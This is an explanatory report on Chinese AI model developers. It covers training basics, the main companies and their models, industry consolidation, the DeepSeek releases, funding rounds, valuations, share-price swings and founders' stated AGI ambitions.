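# Chinese AI developers and industrial language models: funding, competition with Western laboratories, and safety practice

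## The companies and the two kinds of model they build

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other output by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In China, startups and internet groups such as Alibaba and Tencent build these models, and a food-delivery company and a game studio have more recently begun to do the same. Several of these companies aim to build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known Western developers of frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies also work on industrial models (*hangye da moxing*), which engineers adapt to the data and tasks of one industry, such as mining, steel or chip making.

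### How developers train and release a model

The first and broadest training stage is pretraining. Engineers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 32,000. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of "jumps", and the process repeats for "over" and each token after it. DeepSeek pretrained one of its models on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

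After pretraining, a model can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers usually start, as in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), by training the model further on a smaller, curated set of instructions paired with good responses, still using next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), developers use this stage to align models with human preferences and to improve their mathematics and use of tools. During post-training, developers also build in many of their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, they train the model to refuse such requests. Other safeguards, such as filters,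 are placed around the finished product.

All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. DeepSeek-V3 used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and only 5,000 for post-training. Developers have since turned increasingly to post-training for improvements, according to the International AI Safety Report, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

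A developer can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes how DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

When a developer releases open weights, it publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers, and modify it to build a new one. Customers of a closed model use it through an app or a programming interface and never get a copy. Open source in the strict sense would require publishing the training data and code as well as the weights, which few developers do. Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing models, reports in *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* that programmers had built more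 than 113,000 models on Qwen by mid-2025.

Most of the leading Chinese developers release at least some models openly, but their policies can change. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. Alibaba and Zhipu have recently moved partly in the other direction. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports that both released some of their newest models in closed form, at least at first.

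A general model must handle whatever its users type, while an industrial model serves one trade and usually depends on a general model. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Chinese companies had announced dozens of industry-specific models by September 2023, each linked to its maker's core model. The two kinds need different tests. Exam-style tests can rank general models, but a steelworks can learn very little from them about whether an adapted model will catch a fault on its own production line.

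### The developers

In May 2026, Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) listed five leading startups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and StepFun. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it. According to Quartz, two professors founded Zhipu out of Tsinghua University in 2019. It now uses the brand Z.ai and trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) features Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. Yang took his company's Chinese name from Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, according to Gordon's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026).

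Models are the main business of these five companies, while the large technology groups fit theirs into other businesses. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing to the companies that use them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps most of its models closed and has focused on consumers; its Doubao chatbot had 100 million daily users over the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026. ByteDance also led the Chinese market for paid access to models in the first half of 2025, with a 37.5% share according to Caixin (2025), although the whole market was worth just 1.29 billion yuan (about $180 million). Tencent was already promoting its own model in September 2023, but it was also among the first large companies to put DeepSeek's R1 into its main consumer products, according to Hugging Face. Huawei focuses most on industry, and its Pangu models are used in industrial and government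 applications, according to International Business Times' *China's AI Surge 2026*.

Companies from other industries are also building language models. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, asked American readers to imagine Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash developing language models from scratch. Their Chinese counterparts are miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan. Meituan is well advanced. Its LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the company claims to have trained it entirely on Chinese-made chips. miHoYo, the studio behind the game *Genshin Impact*, is at a much earlier stage. Its president, Liu Wei, has promised up to 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) for AI over three years and expects to run one of the country's important model teams within two or three years, as The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported in *米哈游创始人刘伟：希望在2-3年内进入国产大模型第一梯队* (2026). The studio already has a model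 for game production, Glossa. *"溃败"之后，"大伟哥"再投1000亿* (2026), in China Entrepreneur magazine (中国企业家杂志), reports that a more ambitious model was still in preparation in October 2026 and that miHoYo had earlier invested in MiniMax.

| Developer | Founder or parent | Main model line | Main customers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng; High-Flyer | DeepSeek V and R series | Developers worldwide; Chinese public bodies, as Meinhardt and colleagues report |
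| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Tang Jie and a fellow Tsinghua professor | GLM | Programmers; the company is courting governments, as Gordon reports |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | MiniMax M series | Largely foreign: 70% of 2025 revenue, according to Gordon |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Kimi | US software users such as Cursor, Coinbase and DoorDash, as Gordon reports |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Step | Developers who use its open models |
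| Alibaba | Listed e-commerce and cloud group | Qwen | Cloud clients; Alibaba names HP and AstraZeneca |
| ByteDance | Private owner of TikTok | Doubao | Chinese consumers; businesses, through its Volcano Engine cloud |
| Tencent | Operator of WeChat | Hunyuan | Users of its messaging, games and social platforms |
| Baidu | Search company under Robin Li | ERNIE | Users of its search, chatbot and cloud services |
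| Huawei | Telecoms and chip maker | Pangu | Industry and government |
| Xiaomi | Smartphone maker | MiMo | Developers, through the marketplace OpenRouter |
| Meituan | Food-delivery platform | LongCat | Developers who download its open weights |
| miHoYo | Game studio; Liu Wei, Cai Haoyu | Glossa | Its own game production |

### From a hundred models to five startups

Three years earlier the field was far more crowded. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush, and by September 2023 the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 large language models in China, 40% of the world total. That month a Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models". Colville's *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, traces the phrase to March 2023, when an unnamed entrepreneur used it on a technology podcast and predicted that only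 a few strong models would survive the competition. State media adopted the phrase enthusiastically. It reminded some Chinese readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive of 1940, a much-mythologized campaign against the Japanese army.

The number of models passed 300 in 2024, although government statisticians thought only about 100 of them were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Many did much the same things, and their makers resorted to cutting prices. In July 2024 Baidu's Robin Li told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the contest had wasted a huge amount of resources, especially computing power. Li ran one of the competitors and stood to gain from a smaller field, but Colville's account, in which some companies launched a model mainly to avoid looking idle, supports him on the duplication.

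By the end of 2024, the shake-out had reached the six startups that seemed to have survived it, each worth more than $1 billion. The market called Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI the "six little tigers", as Liu (2025) reported in Caixin Weekly. KrASIA relayed a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that two of the six, which it did not name, had cut back their pretraining teams and moved people to applications. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded 01.AI, announced that his company would stop pretraining trillion-parameter models (TechNode, 2025). Pretraining very large models used most of the compute, so a startup that gave it up was in effect no longer competing at the frontier.

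Lee went on to predict that only three Chinese developers would be left, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. So far that looks too few. Caixin's May 2026 list drops 01.AI and Baichuan from the original six and adds DeepSeek. A month later, *China’s AI ‘hundred model’ war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says*, in the South China Morning Post, still described the field as consolidating rapidly. That description fits the startups better than the industry as a whole, since Xiaomi, Meituan and miHoYo were spending money to enter it at the same time.

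### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek, which was never one of the six tigers, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered what Meinhardt and colleagues call the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

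Investors were reacting to how good the models were and how cheaply DeepSeek appeared to have made them. Gordon writes that V3 and R1 matched their American counterparts. Meinhardt and colleagues rate them slightly lower, writing that users liked them because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at every one.

DeepSeek's engineers reported a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, which is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 (a chip made for the Chinese market under US export controls) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is easy to misread because it leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as the engineers stated. It also cannot include the further training that produced R1, since it comes from the report on V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides an outside check, using standard formulas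 that estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of text. It gives about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported number, but a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because it implies a much lower price per hour. The close match in hours makes DeepSeek's count believable and indicates that V3 was efficient engineering consistent with the standard formulas.

Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium soon after the V3 release, although DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support until then. Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles* described the six tigers as facing a test of survival just as DeepSeek, an outsider, drew the attention. Investors were alarmed again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value.

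### Where the figures come from

Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from the companies themselves. Zhipu and MiniMax have published accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and these provide the most reliable financial figures for any of the startups. Private companies don't have to publish accounts, so journalists rely on anonymous sources. Estimates of DeepSeek's value at the end of 2025 ranged from about $1 billion to $150 billion. When the company was raising money in October 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) cited one report of at least $12 billion and another, from CNBC's unnamed sources, of as much as $15 billion. Investors also value startups on run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which can mislead because one good month can produce a high run rate for a company that has booked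 very little revenue.

Test scores have a similar weakness, because developers often publish their own. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that many leading models performed differently under independent testing. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public leaderboards. Analysts often use scores to estimate how many months a Chinese model takes to match a leading US model's score, but the estimate depends on which test they pick.

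Usage is hard to count because anyone with enough hardware can run a model privately once its weights are public. Downloads from Hugging Face and traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models, each capture only part of this usage. Reports from factories and government offices also have gaps. One report from March 2025 found that at least 72 local government agencies had installed DeepSeek models, but this doesn't show how much anyone used them. Government plans are poor evidence of what a mine or a power company has done, though they are good evidence of what Beijing wants.

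Evidence on safety and copying comes from detection reports, safety frameworks and formal models. In a detection report, a developer explains why it believes a rival has distilled its models, so the evidence comes from a competitor of the accused company. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Outside reviewers can compare the policy with the tests a company discloses, but they rarely see inside the company. Economists and other theorists have built formal models of a technology race. These can show under what assumptions a developer would choose pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development by one company or by agreement, but they cannot be used to determine whether those assumptions hold for DeepSeek or OpenAI.

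## Company filings and funding reports: who pays for the developers

Customers pay for only a small part of what Chinese startups spend on their models. Zhipu and MiniMax, the two startups with public accounts, spent 4.4 and 3.2 times their 2025 revenue on research, and investors covered most of the gap.

### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu published its audited 2025 results in March 2026, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan (about $104 million) and the net loss widened to 4.72 billion yuan, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Part of that loss was share-based pay, which uses no cash. The company's adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan, almost exactly what it spent on research and development.

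Mo and Chen, in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, describe on-premise deployment as Zhipu's core business. Customers run the model on their own machines, which suits organisations that want to keep their data in-house. The cloud business, where customers pay to use a model on Zhipu's computers, is growing faster. Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS 2025 Revenue Surges 132%* (2026) reports that it brought in 190 million yuan in 2025, nearly four times as much as in 2024, and that agents for businesses (programs that carry out a task in several steps) brought in another 166 million. That leaves about 368 million yuan, roughly half the total, most of it presumably from on-premise work.

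Cloud customers are more expensive to serve because they use Zhipu's compute instead of their own. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from 56% to 41% in 2025. Quartr attributes the fall to the larger share of cloud business and higher delivery costs.

MiniMax, by contrast, earned $53.1 million of its $79 million in revenue from consumer apps and the other $26 million from developers and businesses, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. Most of its $1.87 billion loss before tax came from revaluing shares. Accounts treat some types of investor shares as debt, so when a company's value rises, the debt grows and the company records a loss without paying anyone. MiniMax (2026) put its adjusted net loss at $250.9 million, slightly more than the year before.

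The table takes Zhipu's figures from Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* and MiniMax's from MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Zhipu revenue | Zhipu research spending | MiniMax revenue | MiniMax loss before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57m yuan | 84m yuan | none | $74m |
| 2023 | 125m yuan | 529m yuan | $3.5m | $269m |
| 2024 | 312m yuan | 2,195m yuan | $30.5m | $465m |
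| 2025 | 724m yuan | 3,180m yuan | $79.0m | $1,872m |

The two companies' research totals combine chip time with salaries, so they don't show what either company pays for compute. MiniMax's research spending rose from $189 million to $253 million in 2025, and Jiemian attributes the increase partly to higher cloud costs for training.

Revenue has continued to grow in 2026, but profit is not much closer. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports unaudited revenue of $116.6 million, nearly four times as much as in the same period of 2025, and gross profit of $20.8 million. Gross profit was 18% of revenue, compared with 25% for the whole of 2025. *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-tip site, gives Zhipu's second-quarter revenue as HK$551 million and its net loss as HK$1.17 billion. If those figures are right, Zhipu's loss was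 about twice its revenue, down from more than six times in 2025.

### The private rounds

StepFun's January funding round is one of the better documented because the company announced it. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan ($717 million), according to Caixin Global's *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (2026). That was more than either Zhipu (HK$4.17 billion) or MiniMax (HK$4.60 billion) raised in its stock market listing earlier that month. In May, Caixin expected StepFun to raise almost $2.5 billion more, at a valuation of about $10 billion.

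Moonshot's valuation has risen faster than any other. It was about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, when the company raised $500 million. Caixin reported that by May, Moonshot had completed a round at $8 billion and opened another at $17 billion, which it soon increased to $18 billion. In July, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was closing a round at $31.5 billion and already arranging the next. In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Moonshot had closed its last private round at about $50 billion, according to finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026). If so, its valuation grew almost twelvefold in ten months.

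DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of nearly 400 billion yuan. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) lists the investors' contributions. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, Tencent put in 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund together put in 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital each contributed about 3 billion, two smaller funds 1.5 billion each, and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund 0.98 billion. These amounts add up to the reported total, which suggests the list is complete.

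Liang's hedge fund could have paid for years of DeepSeek's research without an outside funding round. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) relays reports that DeepSeek needed the round to keep its staff, since rivals were luring researchers away with stock options. Options in a company that has never sold shares are hard to value, and an outside round gives them a price.

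A second round followed within weeks. DeepSeek first wanted 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and ended with about 100 billion, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports nearly the same total, also from unnamed sources. The talks ran from July into October, longer than those for other recent AI rounds, as more investors joined. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cited earlier reports of a slightly higher total, 105.5 billion yuan.

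| Date | Developer | Amount | Valuation | Investors named | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot | $500m | $4.3bn | – | Caixin Global, for the amount |
| January 2026 | StepFun | over 5bn yuan | – | Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, China Life, Tencent | The company, via Caixin Global |
| May 2026 | StepFun | almost $2.5bn (expected) | about $10bn | – | Caixin |
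| May 2026 | Moonshot | – | $18bn (sought) | – | Caixin |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek | about 51bn yuan | nearly 400bn yuan | Liang, Tencent, CATL, NetEase, JD.com, state AI fund | Press reports, in 金融界 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | – | $31.5bn | – | Dina |
| October 2026 | Moonshot | – | about $50bn | – | Unnamed sources, via finanzen.ch |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek | 100bn to 105.5bn yuan | 500bn yuan before the new money | Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, Citic Securities, Monolith | Unnamed sources for the amount; business registry for the investors |

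### Did DeepSeek's second round close as reported?

DeepSeek's new investors are now on the official register. On 19 November, 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reported that a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan had become a shareholder of DeepSeek's operating company, and that 31 new partners had joined the partnership. So the round went through, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, and the registry entry doesn't include the amount.

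Calculating the investors' stake helps to test the reported figure. A company's pre-money value is what it is worth before investors pay in, and its post-money value includes their cash. If DeepSeek was worth 500 billion yuan before investors added 100 billion, it was worth 600 billion afterwards. Their stake is 100 divided by 600, or one sixth (16.7%). Dividing by the pre-money value would wrongly give 20%, because it leaves out the new money, which also belongs to the company.

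According to Yicai Global, Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.3%, close to the one sixth in the example. The registered capital rose by 21.1%. If the existing shares were worth 500 billion yuan, new shares at the same price would have cost 21.1% of that, or 105.5 billion yuan, which matches the reported total to the first decimal place. This may not be independent confirmation, since someone may have calculated the reported total from the registry in the same way. But Bloomberg's sources had given a total of about 100 billion yuan before the registry change became public, and the size of the new stake is consistent with that figure too.

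The partners' registered contributions to Hangzhou Chengyan total only 3.44 billion yuan, about a thirtieth of the reported round. Registered capital often differs from the price investors pay, so the gap doesn't refute the reports, but the registry cannot confirm that 105.5 billion yuan changed hands. Published post-money valuations also differ slightly. Yicai Global gives 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion), while etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives 607.8 billion.

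### What the investors want

Most of the investors in the second round are companies that might use DeepSeek's models or sell it something. Tencent and three CATL funds each contributed 9.6% of the round, or about 10 billion yuan apiece if the total is right. China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities contributed 7.7% each. The carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea, the phone maker Vivo, and Luxshare, which assembles products for Apple, also took part. etnet also lists the memory-chip maker CXMT and a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, and says the shareholders now cover the whole computing supply chain, from electricity generation to finished devices.

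According to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, most of the industrial investors were interested in later cooperation on applications, while the financial firms cared more about valuation and returns. Many investors also hoped to support Chinese models. The interest in cooperation is plausible for a carmaker or a phone company, which could build a model into its products. What Midea or CATL expects to gain is less clear, and a stake in DeepSeek doesn't show that any of the industrial investors has used a model in a factory.

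None of them got much say in return. According to the same article, the terms were almost impossible to negotiate, and investors received only limited information about the company. Gordon, citing The Information, reports that commercial investors in the June round, including Tencent, JD.com and CATL, agreed to forgo voting rights and not to sell for five years. Companies that accept such terms are betting on a long relationship, or on a large rise in value by the time they can sell.

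StepFun has a similar mix of backers. Its January round brought in a Shanghai state investment company and the insurer China Life, and Tencent increased its existing stake. StepFun supplies models to the phone makers Honor, Oppo and ZTE, and its new chairman, Yin Qi, also chairs a listed company, Chongqing Afari Technology. Tencent has also invested in Moonshot and DeepSeek, even though it builds its own models. Alibaba, another Moonshot investor, makes models that compete with Moonshot's Kimi. These investments make both groups less dependent on the work of their own engineers.

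### How much the state controls

State money is an important part of this funding. Caixin found that new capital for Chinese investment funds came mainly from state-backed investors contributing yuan. According to 世界新聞網, state investors supplied more than a fifth of DeepSeek's second round, although some stayed out because of how the company structured the deal. The round sold a 17.3% stake, so the state investors' share is at least about 3.5% of DeepSeek. The state AI fund's June investment adds only about 0.2%, bringing known state holdings to roughly 4% of the company, or somewhat more.

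Liang's position is much stronger, since on paper he can outvote everyone else combined. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* puts his stake at 67.4%, down from 81.65%, the drop one would expect from the new shares. He also controls the company that manages Hangzhou Chengyan.

In June, DeepSeek gave the state AI fund better terms than it gave commercial investors. The fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and was free to sell at any time. According to reporting on the second round, state-level funds were also the exception to the rule against voting rights. Votes attached to well under 1% of the shares cannot by themselves let Beijing direct the company's research, and no published document describes a veto or a special share. China Mobile is state-owned, but it also has commercial reasons to want access to a leading model, and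 nobody has shown that the government told it to invest.

The government's power over listings is better documented than any influence it has as a shareholder. Gordon points out that a mainland company needs approval from China's securities regulator even to list in Hong Kong, and companies in strategic technologies may find it difficult to get. Beijing has also been pressing startups to give up offshore holding companies before they list. Moonshot has been dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' shares into its main Chinese company, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, and StepFun had already done the same. These rules apply whether or not the state owns shares, and they give Beijing a say in who can invest, where the company is based and when early backers can cash out.

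### Capital on the American side

DeepSeek's two rounds total about 156 billion yuan, or $23 billion, and nearly 3 billion of that was Liang's own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's stock market listing in November was a $119.5 billion deal, more than seven times the size of DeepSeek's second round.

Market values are just as far apart. The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. On the latest figures, DeepSeek is worth about $92 billion, Moonshot $50 billion, Zhipu $23 billion, StepFun perhaps $10 billion and MiniMax around $6 billion. Together they are worth about a tenth as much as Anthropic. Even this somewhat overstates the Chinese companies' value, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun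 agreed their valuations privately, while the stock market sets those of Zhipu and MiniMax.

A fairer comparison would include the big technology groups, which can pay for models out of their other businesses. Caixin reports that private trades in ByteDance shares valued the company at around $600 billion in May, more than six times DeepSeek's latest valuation. According to Mint's *Hong Kong’s Bear Turn Leaves Mega Stock Listings Under Water*, Alibaba raised $10.2 billion in August by selling new shares, about two thirds as much as DeepSeek raised in its second round. These figures indicate what the two groups can afford, but do not show how much they spend on AI.

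DeepSeek's latest round narrows the funding gap with Western laboratories, but a large gap remains. How much this matters depends on what the money buys. A company with cheaper training methods or lower salaries can do more with the same sum, but restrictions on advanced chips mean that Chinese developers can't always buy the computing power they want, even with extra money.

### The fall in Zhipu and MiniMax shares

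Early buyers of shares in the two listed startups made large gains on paper, but most of those gains have since disappeared. MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 in January, and the price more than doubled on the first day and reached HK$1,330 in March. On 22 October the shares closed at HK$160.70, below the issue price for the first time, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). By 20 November they had fallen more than 90% from the peak, a loss of HK$432 billion in market value, according to Forbes estimates reported in Minval Politika's *Китайский мультимиллиардер потерял 90% состояния за восемь месяцев* (2026).

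Zhipu's shares peaked later and have held up slightly better. They almost halved in the two weeks to 12 June, as the lock-up on early investors' shares neared its end, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). They then recovered the whole loss and peaked at HK$2,980 on 22 June. On 1 December they closed at HK$379.20, 87% below that peak but still roughly three times the January listing price.

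The ratio of Zhipu's market value to its revenue shows how optimistic investors were. On 29 May the share price reached HK$1,993, which valued the company's 446 million shares at HK$889 billion, or about 773 billion yuan. That was about 1,070 times its 2025 revenue of 0.724 billion yuan. On 1 December the company was worth around HK$177 billion, or 150 billion yuan, about 210 times the same revenue.

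This ratio depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. Zhipu's second-quarter revenue of HK$551 million is HK$2.2 billion annualized, which puts the company at about 80 times revenue. In May, Caixin put both Zhipu and MiniMax at more than 100 times run rate, while Anthropic was at 20 to 30 times. Using last year's sales makes a fast-growing company look more expensive, but one good month can inflate the run rate and make a company look cheaper.

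Several things pushed the shares down. A price war among Chinese developers raised doubts that anyone could profit from selling access to models. In September, DeepSeek set off one of the drops by releasing a cheap new model, V4.1 Flash. In November, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. 黃 cites an analyst in *智譜從暴漲近20倍到暴跌85%* who says this could raise costs and slow model development. By then, investors had also started selling AI shares around the world. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading and fell 8.5% on the second.

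Share prices can also rise quickly. Leung (2026) reported in *MiniMax surges 19% on new model buzz, Hong Kong stocks slip* that MiniMax rose 19% on 3 December on rumours about its M4 model. It rose another 14.9% at the next day's opening, after the launch. Swings of this size suggest that investors have very little idea what these companies are worth, and that a new model affects the price at least as much as the accounts do.

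### Planned listings and the argument over valuations

Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing and hopes to raise up to $5 billion in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. StepFun is also preparing to list in Hong Kong and is considering a share sale of about $500 million. Zhipu has announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing in Shanghai.

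DeepSeek is aiming to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. In July the earliest date mentioned was the second quarter of 2027, but by October unnamed sources in Mint were suggesting early 2027. That may be optimistic, because in September Citic Securities was still examining the company, and the two had not signed the agreement for the "tutoring" period that comes before a mainland listing. In late November, 世界新聞網 was still reporting that DeepSeek planned to start the process before the end of the year.

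Regulators could delay all of this. The Financial Times reported in November, citing three unidentified people, that China's securities regulator had informally told investment banks about a pause in new listings. Late that month the cabinet promised to support the stock market but also to crack down on "pseudo-tech" companies trying to exploit it. A developer with a widely used model is unlikely to be labelled "pseudo-tech", but tighter checks could slow its listing application too.

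The case for high valuations rests on growth. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each reportedly reached a run rate of $1 billion, and Moonshot is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. At $50 billion, Moonshot would be worth 50 times its current run rate, or 25 times its target, which is similar to Anthropic's multiple in May. DeepSeek's multiple, at $92 billion, is about 92. Very few model developers are publicly listed, so investors who want to own one have little choice. Kieron Poon of Aberdeen Investments told Bloomberg that having Anthropic on the market should make other developers easier to value.

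These run rates may be unreliable. DeepSeek's comes from unnamed people who later described what Liang told investors while he was raising money from them. Moonshot's was $1 billion in August according to one account and about $1 billion in early October according to another. If both are accurate, it barely grew in between, and doubling it by December would be difficult. It is equally possible that the second figure was out of date.

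Sceptics also point out that neither listed company has found a way to make money. Thea Jamison of Change Global Investment told Bloomberg that investors had become more interested in returns during the second half of 2026. Eight of the ten largest new listings in Hong Kong this year were below their offer price at the end of November, according to Mint, and Maxence Visseau of Arkevium Capital expects buyers to demand bigger discounts in 2027. Moonshot is likely to face those buyers first. If they refuse to value it anywhere near $50 billion, the valuations of DeepSeek and StepFun will be hard to defend, and the developers will have to rely more on backers such as Tencent, CATL and the state, which have reasons besides quick profit to keep funding them.

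## What founders and government plans say the models are for

Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's first outside investors that profit was not his priority. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported in May that he would put research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of commercialization. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The government's main plan for AI, which the cabinet published in August 2025, sets targets for how widely the country uses the technology and does not mention AGI.

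### What Liang Wenfeng wants from DeepSeek

Liang had named the same goal long before he sought outside money. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, "Our destination is AGI," and added that language models might be a necessary path to it, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025).

The most detailed but least certain account of Liang's plans comes from minutes and a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, which spread across the Chinese internet in July 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang described them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Bloomberg had not verified the posts either, according to Fortune (2026), but people familiar with the matter said Liang had suspended the next funding round, partly out of frustration at the online reports. His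 reaction suggests the leak was at least partly accurate, although a fake might have annoyed him just as much. The leak is the source for his timetable and figures, but there is separate evidence for his AGI goal. A month before the leak, Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, cited an unnamed source who said Liang repeated the goal throughout the meeting.

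According to the minutes, Liang expects AI to develop in stages. Models first learned to reason in written steps, and agents came next. After that he expects continual learning, then AI that improves itself, and finally robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Today's models stop learning when their training ends, whereas a continual learner would keep acquiring knowledge. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang admits that nobody in the world has found a working method for continual learning. He wants to solve this problem first because he thinks it would speed up all the later research. He also wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful to DeepSeek before anyone else, so that its researchers can build the following version faster.

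ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour fundraising meeting. Such a meeting is an unlikely place to discuss them, but Liang was describing AI that would take over part of its own development, a prospect that worries many safety researchers.

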